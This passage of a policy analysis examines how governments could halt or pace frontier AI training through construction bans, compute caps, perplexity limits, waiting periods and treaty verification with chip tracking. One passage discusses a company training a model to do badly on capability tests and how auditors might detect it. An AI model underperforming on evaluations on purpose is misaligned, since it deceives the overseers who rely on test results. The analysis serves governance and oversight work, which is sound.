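| National bill | New construction | Proposed | None |
| St. Charles ban | New construction for one year | Adopted August 2025 | None |

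Sanders mentions "existential threats" among his reasons. Hochul cites utility bills, water and noise, and New Mexico's lawmakers want data centres to cover their own energy costs. A developer could meet all the conditions Hochul and New Mexico's lawmakers might set and still train any model it liked. It could also build elsewhere, as the trade group Tech:NYC predicted in WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Building elsewhere would still spare New York's grid, but it would allow training to continue.

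The size limits were not designed with training in mind either. A site drawing slightly less than 50 megawatts would escape New York's order. At the efficiency of the Grok 4 run, it could match that run's total computation in about 260 days. That is just under nine months, the point beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense.

### Training and use in the same building

The hypothetical company Marlow has reserved 150,000 chips. A construction ban could delay its successor model for years if the data centre for those chips is unfinished, but would have no effect if the centre is already running. The chips already in operation are enough for many training runs the size of Grok 4's, and their owners could switch any of them from serving customers to training. They could also put more efficient chips in the same buildings.

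A worldwide construction ban would matter more for much larger runs. Epoch AI's hypothetical run, with a hundred times Grok 4's compute, would need ten gigawatts, more than ten sites the size of Colossus 2 would use. Without new construction, assembling that much power for one run would be very difficult, though another run the size of Astra's would still be possible.

Cutting the power also works on existing sites that depend on the grid. Texas already requires new large customers to accept disconnection in an emergency, so a cut-off there would not need an entirely new system. But it would stop service to Marlow's customers as well as the training run. Barnett therefore treats switching off the chips as a last resort, for when states don't trust any subtler way of monitoring the chips. Inspectors could at least confirm that chips were disconnected without examining anyone's software.

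Rationing power would be milder but easier to evade. Suppose the government halved the supply to Marlow's data centre. Marlow might turn away customers and keep training on the chips it could still power. To prevent that, the government would need to know what the chips were computing, and an electricity meter doesn't measure that.

### What investors and towns would lose

Much of the money now going into data centres depends on future growth. According to Ramzanali, J.P. Morgan's analysts expect $5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending over five years and estimate that the industry needs $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. The consultancy Bain puts the required revenue at $2 trillion. Even Anthropic's $65 billion a year is far below either estimate. A halt that made investors doubt the growth could therefore lower share prices before it reduced sales.

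Many people own those shares without having chosen to invest in AI. Seven large technology companies make up 35% of the American stock market, and pension funds and life insurers help finance data centres. Ramzanali cites an estimate that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust could cost American households more than $20 trillion. But he is describing the collapse of a bubble, and a halt on training need not cause a crash that large. He also argues that the boom may collapse without a halt.

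Local opposition to a halt may be weaker. Oracle representatives have said that the Stargate campus will bring Abilene 1,000 long-term jobs and about $30 million a year, even after tax reductions. But the Texas Tribune put the staff needed to run the site at about 100, and rents in the town have risen by nearly half, according to Kern. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that only 11% of recent data-centre bills offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in an earlier count. Nathan Small, a New Mexico legislator and early backer of Project Jupiter, now supports a moratorium.

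Supporters of a halt can reply that it would leave existing models on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their customers and find new ones without the cost of training successors. If the halt covered everyone, they would also have less need to outspend each other. This is a good answer to the fear that a halt would wipe out the industry's income, but continued sales wouldn't protect investors who bought in expecting profits from much better models. Their losses would depend on how much of the expected growth could come from wider use of existing models. Cutting off electricity would also take away the income from existing models, so the companies would have much more reason to fight it.

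## What would a halt limit, and how long would the limit hold?

Whichever input governments control, a halt also needs a rule defining which computing is forbidden. The rule could limit the amount of arithmetic in a training run, the abilities the finished model shows in tests, or how a company uses its chips, models and staff. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so the choice of rule affects both whom a halt covers and how long it lasts. A rule that stops the engineers at Marlow, the hypothetical company, in 2027 might let them legally train an equally capable model in 2030.

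### Total computation

A compute threshold is the easiest limit to apply in advance. Marlow can work out a run's total FLOP before starting it, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Lawmakers have used such thresholds, though to trigger extra duties rather than bans. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. An American executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Caputo recounts in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025).

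A fixed threshold covers more models each year as developers buy more chips. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. On current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI by international agreement. Four of them set a limit on the compute that can legally be used in a training run. The limit is 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' proposal, 10^25 in Al Ramiah and colleagues', and 10^27 in the other two. Grok 4's training run, which used about 5×10^26 FLOP, would have been legal under a limit of 10^27.

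A FLOP cap misses any improvement that comes from running a model for longer, because the extra computation on each question adds nothing to the training total. Caputo made this objection to the legal thresholds in January 2025, when developers had begun to sell "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. He also thought that pretraining might be close to its limits, which now looks wrong because OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026, but his objection to the thresholds still holds.

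Companies could evade the cap by counting one long run as several short ones, or by leaving out the computation that produced the training data. A careful rule would count all the computation that went into a set of weights, including the training of any earlier model they were built from. The draft by Scher and colleagues also has a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Without a limit like this, a developer could keep improving an existing frontier model in small, legal steps.

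### What the finished model can do

A limit on measured capability is closer to what people worry about. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many test results into a single score, and the group would add private tests that developers can't prepare for. Better training methods don't weaken this kind of limit, because a model that reaches the forbidden score breaks the rule however little computation was used to train it.

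Timing is the main difficulty. Developers often find out what a model can do only after they have built it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. If a new model exceeds the limit, its weights already exist, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Regulators would therefore have to set the limit well below the capability level they fear and guess how large a jump one run might produce.

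A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model some extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out abilities it already has, and by checking the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both checks require much more access than counting chips does.

### Perplexity

In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He made the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers take a text that was not in its training data, look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

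log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, and lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

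OpenAI's published scores measure how well its models predict the company's own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models have scored below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. Pachocki associates these small steps with large changes in ability. He reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better, but he hasn't proposed a first limit or a date.

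Unlike a FLOP cap, a perplexity limit remains as strict when pretraining becomes more efficient. A score of 0.76 counts the same even if a developer reaches it with a tenth of the computation. The limit can also take effect before the model is complete, because developers track this score during pretraining and, as Caputo notes, can roughly forecast it from the amount of computation and data.

Perplexity captures little of what post-training adds, however. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason in writing greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI gained from reasoning models up to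 late 2025. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could most likely then help build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

Prediction scores are harder to compare between companies than between one company's models, because developers cut text into tokens differently and an average per token depends on how long the tokens are. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, which is a fair comparison only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI shared its test text. Measuring prediction error per byte instead of per token would remove part of the problem, but everyone would still need a common test. Any text also has some unpredictability that no model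 can remove, so prediction error has a minimum. Nobody knows what that minimum is, and Pachocki expects that near it small improvements in the score will mean larger gains in intelligence.

Larsen and colleagues add that a company could game the score. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would give zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this crude trick, but they would need to read the training methods and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as a start, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They consider it weaker than other pacing proposals, partly because unused research would build up into an overhang.

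### Waiting periods

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement by keeping each new model from immediately working on its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes speed limits among five principles for legislation, but still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

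The effect of a wait depends on how often new models arrive. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If models come one to two months apart, a 14-day wait takes up a quarter to a half of the gap. A 90-day wait would have kept the July model out of research until October, by which time at least one newer model had finished training. The AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month wait, which at this pace would leave researchers with models several generations old. A fixed wait also becomes stricter as progress speeds up, because models then improve more in the same nine months.

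Even a total ban on AI help would leave a good deal of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If these figures are right, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI help. METR stressed that both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a waiting period mainly limits acceleration, and people could still train larger models with older assistants.

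The rule also needs definitions of a new model and of AI research. A company might call a new model an update, or assign it to general engineering work that also helps the training team. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these distinctions with practice. It prefers exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too easy to game.

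### A required share for customers

Another AI Futures Project proposal would require a company to use at least 70% of its computing power for inference for outside customers and perhaps 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The company would have to publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share, so using that share for commercial advantage would give the benefit to competitors too. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause, because the company couldn't train at all.

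This rule covers the thousands of experiments that a cap on single runs does not cover. But even a small share of a very large company's chips is a lot. OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. Five per cent of that is 85,000, enough to perform about 3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, which is more than half the compute used in the Grok 4 run.

Growth in chip stocks would weaken the rule further. If a company's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent worldwide rate, after one year the 30% not reserved for customers would about equal its entire original stock. Regulators would have to raise the customers' share every year or stop companies from adding chips.

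Some inference for customers can also help train new models. An outside firm could use a company's model to write training examples and sell them back, or the company could train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both and have auditors with extensive access check what the chips are doing. Companies might also generate a large stock of training data before the rule began. Even with a share of 100%, engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

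### How a FLOP cap erodes

The time until better methods let a run at the cap match a larger one is:

years = ln(larger run's FLOP ÷ cap) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

The proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is 1/500 of the 5×10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4. If efficiency triples every year, a run at the cap would match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years (ln 500 ÷ ln 3). Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from 3-fold to 60-fold, and the table adds 6-fold as an intermediate case. The rows for Astra use the earlier rough guess of 10^27 FLOP.

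| Run to match | Cap in FLOP | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (5×10^26) | 10^24 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4 (5×10^26) | 10^25 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Astra (about 10^27) | 10^24 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Astra (about 10^27) | 10^25 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The time needed for a smaller run to match a larger one is measured from the date of the larger run's methods, not from the date of the halt. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If the compute needed to match it falls 60-fold a year, the highest estimate, someone should be able to do so with 290 H100s running for 100 days by about January 2027. If it falls threefold a year, this would not be possible before 2031. The highest estimate will soon be easy to test.

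Regulators could lower the cap each year to keep the permitted ability constant, but this quickly becomes impractical. After three years of threefold annual gains, the cap would have to fall from about 290 H100s running for 100 days to about 11. With sixfold annual gains, it would have to fall to one or two. Many universities and small companies would then own enough hardware to exceed the cap.

### Why the estimates differ

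Researchers estimate efficiency indirectly. They compare models from different years, estimate how much computation each one took to train, and calculate how much less a newer model needs to reach the same score. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this method to estimate that efficiency improves by a factor of about 3.5 a year, close to a well-known estimate from 2024. At that rate, legal runs under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4 after about five years.

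Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the studies count. A study that measures only how well models predict ordinary text will miss most of what post-training adds, so it will tend to produce a lower rate than one that uses tests of mathematics or programming, which capture those gains. Some researchers count only better algorithms, while others include better training data and distillation. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can learn from the leader's published methods and train on its model's answers.

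For a halt, the catch-up rate is more relevant until legal runs match today's best models. After that, developers would have no stronger model to learn from unless someone had broken the rule, and progress might slow. A reasonable planner would therefore expect a cap of 10^24 FLOP to keep legal runs below Grok 4's level of ability for two to five years, but would not rely on the upper end.

### Would a halt slow the research too?

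All these rates come from years when researchers' computing power grew every year. Researchers use much of that power to test new methods, so a halt that froze the number of chips would leave them running fewer experiments than they otherwise would. Some methods also save little or no computing power in small runs but a great deal in large ones. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, gained its advantage over older designs largely as models grew. If no one may run a large test, researchers could miss the next such method or fail to recognise its value.

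A cap on the size of single training runs might speed up algorithmic progress. A company that could no longer use its chips for one large run would have more of them free for small experiments, and a strong reason to look for methods that perform well under the cap. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could complete nearly 6,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP every 100 days. A cap is therefore likely to slow algorithmic progress only if governments also limit the total number of chips or what companies may do with them.

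The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, can be used to roughly estimate the effect of freezing growth in computing power. A member of the project informally ran a modified version with the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters. With normal growth, the model forecast an "Automated Coder", a system that fully automates coding, in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. When computing power for experiments and training stopped growing at the start of 2027, it forecast the Automated Coder in 2039 and superintelligence more than five years after that.

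The result depends heavily on how much experiments matter. The project assumes, based on interviews and surveys, that a tenfold increase in computing power for experiments multiplies effective research effort by about 2.5. It assumes that a hundredfold increase in coding labour only about doubles it. Computing power for experiments is growing about threefold a year, and the project expects this to slow to twofold by 2030. Human labour is growing more slowly. On these assumptions, experiments supply roughly 70% of the growth in research effort, so freezing them removes most of that growth.

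The date of the freeze matters nearly as much. If growth stopped at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder would arrive in March 2031, only about a year later than without a freeze, because companies would already have many more chips and would keep them. The modeled freeze is also less than a halt, since developers could still train models of the size possible in 2027. A treaty that also banned large training runs might delay the milestones further. The estimate rests on opinions about research productivity that are hard to check, so a delay of nine years is much less certain than the claim that an earlier freeze delays the milestones longer.

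### Gains without a larger run

A developer under a cap on training compute can still improve its models through reinforcement learning. The compute this uses counts towards the cap only if the rule covers post-training, and the rule must also specify whether to include the compute used to generate the model's attempts. Excluding this compute would let companies make large gains from pretrained models they already have, but including it would bring much of the computation behind ordinary product updates under the cap, and companies would press for exceptions.

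Longer inference is harder to restrict because the weights don't change. Barnett says that governments might have to monitor inference if running existing models for longer made them dangerous. He thinks this would be easier if dangerous results took a great deal of computing, because only large clusters could produce them, and those clusters would already be under supervision.

Distributed training also weakens the assumption that a large run needs one enormous site. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their changes, instead of exchanging corrections after every step. Decoupled DiLoCo, a later version, reduces the time that groups spend waiting for one another, so a fault in one group delays the others less. Developers want these methods because finding electricity for several medium-sized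 sites is easier than finding it for one giant site. Epoch AI considered spreading its hypothetical ten-gigawatt run across sites for the same reason.

A cap on FLOP still covers a run that uses such methods if the rule counts every site that contributes to the same weights, but a limit on the size of a single data centre would not. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory allowed in unmonitored clusters, or by monitoring smaller ones. This would bring many more owners under supervision.

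### AI research on existing chips

The most worrying threat to the limit is AI that does the research itself. If models could find better training methods as well as people can, a company could run thousands of copies on the chips it already has. A halt on new training runs wouldn't stop those copies, and their discoveries would reduce the computation needed to train the next model.

METR's findings at Anthropic are the best outside evidence of how far this acceleration has gone. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, according to The Indian Express, and estimated the true speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. METR also found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next year, though Infobae reports that it had little confidence in this conclusion. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development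 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a summary of METR's conclusions by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The index behind the 1.9 figure measures tasks that are easy to mark, and it may exaggerate real improvement. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing throughout the period, so METR's study doesn't show how fast AI-assisted research would go if the supply of chips stopped growing.

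Experiments could become the bottleneck in AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, more coding labour can raise research effort at most 15-fold, because even an unlimited number of AI programmers would have to wait for test runs. But Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, similar to what mathematicians at OpenAI saw when a single model produced one result after another on problems they had long thought about. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but notes that researchers in the field have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and an AI might find such ideas without needing many more chips. He attributes OpenAI's rapid pretraining gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, with a smaller part from automation.

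### Where enforcement breaks down

As efficiency improves, inspectors have to look for smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten define the "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold, in FLOP or a similar unit, at which a policy stops working. They apply it to three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rule, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. Monitoring known chips gets more expensive as the threshold falls, but it can still work because inspectors watch each chip individually. Tracking new chips also works fairly well while so few factories make them. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical much sooner.

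They estimate that sites become hard to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if the owners make no effort to conceal them. That many chips could perform about 3.5×10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, which exceeds caps of 10^24 and 10^25 but is well below a cap of 10^27. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies might be able to find smaller sites.

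The erosion formula gives a rough estimate of when a cluster of 10,000 H100s could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in 100 days. Grok 4's training run used about 14 times the compute that such a cluster could supply in that time. If efficiency improved threefold each year, the cluster could close the gap in 2.4 years. A sixfold yearly gain would shorten that to 1.5 years, and a sixtyfold gain to about eight months. Since Grok 4 dates from mid-2025, the cluster may already be large enough on the faster estimates. To maintain a halt, inspectors would have to find hidden chips before researchers' efficiency gains made them sufficient for a dangerous run. If every new chip were also monitored, inspectors would at least be searching for a fixed number.

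Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: failures to track or monitor hardware, weakening of training thresholds, the creation or release of dangerous models, and loss of political support. He rates each by how hard it would be to reverse. A government could still reduce companies' political influence or persuade a state to accept inspections it had refused, but it would be almost impossible to take back a more efficient training method that researchers everywhere had learned, or a dangerous model that people had downloaded. Barnett warns that governments may not be able to tell when it is too late to recover the option, so he wants them to build up their powers before they are sure they need them.

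One failure on his list can also make another worse. A few thousand hidden chips matter little while a dangerous model takes 100,000 to train, but with better algorithms a few thousand could be enough. If algorithms kept improving for long enough, a single consumer graphics card might suffice, and controlling chips would then be hopeless. There is no estimate of when that would happen, or of whether the laws of computation allow it.

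### Restrictions on research

The remaining option is to slow the search for better methods. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The rates above explain why, since efficiency doubles in less than eight months if it triples each year, and in less than five months if it grows sixfold. Larsen and colleagues also want limits on pretraining research alongside any perplexity limit, so that companies don't accumulate methods they can't yet use.

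Barnett would aim the restrictions at work that makes AI more capable in general, and leave specialised and harmless uses alone. Inspectors could keep a list of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret project. But researchers could move to countries that refuse inspections, and states would be reluctant to open classified laboratories to foreigners. A state with no secret programme would struggle to prove it had none.

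The boundary would be hard to draw even with full access. A method that makes inference cheaper can also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because much of that training consists of generating attempts. Safety researchers' findings about how models learn may help someone train a better model. Companies could describe a project in whichever way the rules allowed. A narrow restriction would leave many useful discoveries legal, but broadening it would stop work that makes existing models safer or cheaper.

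Automated research would undermine the restrictions further. Inspectors can learn what human scientists are working on by interviewing them, but a company might need only a few people to direct thousands of copies of a model. Inspectors would then have to check what companies ask their existing models to do. Running those models is inference, which most plans for a halt would not restrict.

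## Could rival states check that a halt is being kept?

The United States and China would each have reason to cheat on a halt, because a government that kept training in secret could overtake one that had stopped. Neither is likely to stop on the other's word, so a halt between them needs verification, meaning ways for one state to confirm that another is keeping the rules. Some of the proposed methods, such as sending inspectors to count equipment, have long been used in arms control. Others depend on security features that nobody has yet built into a chip.

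### The MIRI draft agreement

The fullest proposal is the treaty text that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others later. Any other state could join the treaty as an ordinary party. A technical body under the Council would keep a register of chips, organise inspections and revise the limits. Either Council member could veto the body's decisions, but in an emergency the body's director could change a limit immediately for up to thirty days.

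| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP on models that predate the agreement | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Linked chips totalling more than 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days; owners' governments update the register every 90 days |
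| Moving registered chips | Needs 14 days' notice and approval |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 a year in each country |
| Leaving the agreement | Needs 12 months' notice and the removal or disabling of large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, using low-precision arithmetic that roughly doubles the chips' speed. Owners of so few chips could therefore train without supervision, but a forbidden run would be very slow. The hospital in Porto has eight chips and would not have to register them.

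A developer planning a run in the monitored band would hand over its code, its training data and an estimate of the total computation. It could use only approved training methods, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The draft restricts work on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and could place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate from the contributor lists of published models that the leading companies employ about 5,000 relevant researchers, few enough to keep track of.

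The draft treaty has a serious gap. Inspecting a suspected site requires consensus on the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also block a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own checks, using their intelligence services and everything the technical body collects. In practice, the two countries would police each other, and the treaty would mainly give them better information for doing so.

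### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run across scattered sites, which makes any single building less informative, while the chips all come from a few factories. Owners would first declare their chips. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. From then on, other inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to its declared site.

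Governments could begin checking immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates how ready each one is. It counts physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records and trade data analysis as usable now. A worldwide chip register still needs engineering work but no new science.

Inspectors would need an extremely accurate count of chips to enforce the draft's limit. The 290 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days are about 1/70,000 of the chips sold by the end of 2025. A worldwide count is unlikely to be that accurate, so inspectors would need other ways to notice a few hundred missing chips.

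Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within five thousandths of a second proves that whatever answered is within 750 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from a different machine. Owners of older chips could also decline to install the software this requires. The method would help inspectors track chips they had already counted, but not find any they had missed.

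### Checking what declared chips do

Suppose the inspectors have counted Marlow's 150,000 chips. Marlow may keep using them to serve customers but may not train its successor model, so the inspectors need to tell the two uses apart.

Training and inference usually differ in how they use power, memory and network links. Ansari reports that software trained to recognise these patterns identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in that test weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who are. He also found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

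Another approach is to make large-scale training impractical on the declared chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting the chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the constant corrections that chips exchange in training. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But it is becoming less reliable, because some models can now be trained over slow links. INTELLECT-1 was trained at scattered sites that combined their changes only once every 38 minutes, and start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, so limiting the links may still work for some years.

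Compute accounting draws on several of these checks. The data centre records every job, inspectors confirm as much of the record as they can, and the owner must show that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Over 100 days, Marlow's chips supply 360 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 of those hours, or 0.19%. If inspectors confirmed 95% of the record, the remaining 18 million hours would be enough for about 26 forbidden runs of that size. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need almost twice as many hours as the whole site could supply in that time.

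Inspectors could narrow the gap by rerunning randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and comparing the results. If each check reliably exposes a false entry, then:

chance of catching a violation = 1 − (1 − share of hours falsified)^(number of hours checked)

If 0.19% of the hours were falsified, 2,000 random checks would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one false entry. The checks would take very little computing, but Marlow would have to send its code and data to a computer that both governments trusted not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The chips would also have to keep a record of their work that the owner couldn't alter.

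Today's chips can already record some of what they run. An H100 counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the chip's built-in software. It can also run a job in a sealed-off part of the chip and produce a signed statement of what ran. Ansari found that existing versions of this feature did not yet cover jobs spread over many GPUs, which include all large training runs. A more ambitious design adds a second processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip.

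Estimates of how long the more ambitious designs would take vary. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the watching processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. On that estimate, a system begun in January 2027 would be ready between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Better training methods may let legal runs under a 10^24 cap match Grok 4 within two to five years, so if a halt waited for this hardware, the cap could already be too high to prevent models that capable.

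Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't need to be impossible to break. A state's laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but they could hardly tamper with thousands by hand without leaving traces that inspectors could find. He is more worried about a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacturing, because it would affect every chip in a production run. China would have good reason to raise this concern about American-designed monitoring hardware, and the United States would have the same concern about Huawei's.

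The table gives Ansari's ratings for the main methods, except for whistleblowers and interviews. That entry reflects Scher and Thiergart's view that these methods have strong precedent.

| Task | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Inspectors counting them | Usable now | Needs a lot of staff and access |
| Finding chips | Worldwide chip register | Needs engineering | Misses smuggled chips |
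| Finding chips | Timed replies from chips | Needs engineering | Stolen keys |
| Checking use | Recognising training from power and network data | Usable now with cooperative owners | Untested against deliberate disguise |
| Checking use | Slow links between groups of chips | Needs engineering | Better methods for scattered training |
| Checking use | Proof of what a chip trained | Needs research | No secure, efficient method yet |
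| Checking use | Tamper-resistant counters on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Checking use | Codes from several states needed to start a run | Idea only | No prototype or agreed control of the codes |
| Finding hidden sites | Power and heat readings | Usable now for large sites | Can't identify the work |
| Finding hidden sites | Whistleblowers and interviews | Long used in other fields | Depends on someone talking |

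### Looking for undeclared sites

Small data centres are much harder to spot than large ones. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is far below what they expect outside observers to detect, and they concede that enforcing it would be challenging.

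For smaller sites, governments would depend on insiders to report violations. Someone has to buy the chips, install them and write the training code, and any of these people might object to the project or want to leave the country. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent workers from reporting violations, forbid retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These protections could deter a company, but they would be less effective against a state that picked loyal staff and kept them and their families under watch.

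A violator could also split a run into parts that each look harmless. Ansari describes a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8×10^23 FLOP. The analysis showed that BLOOM's developers could in theory have presented the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft's monitoring begins. If the jobs went to different cloud companies, an inspector would have to compare all the companies' records to see that the jobs belonged together.

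### Inspectors inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. The request seemed to imply that an agreement would have to wait for these tools.

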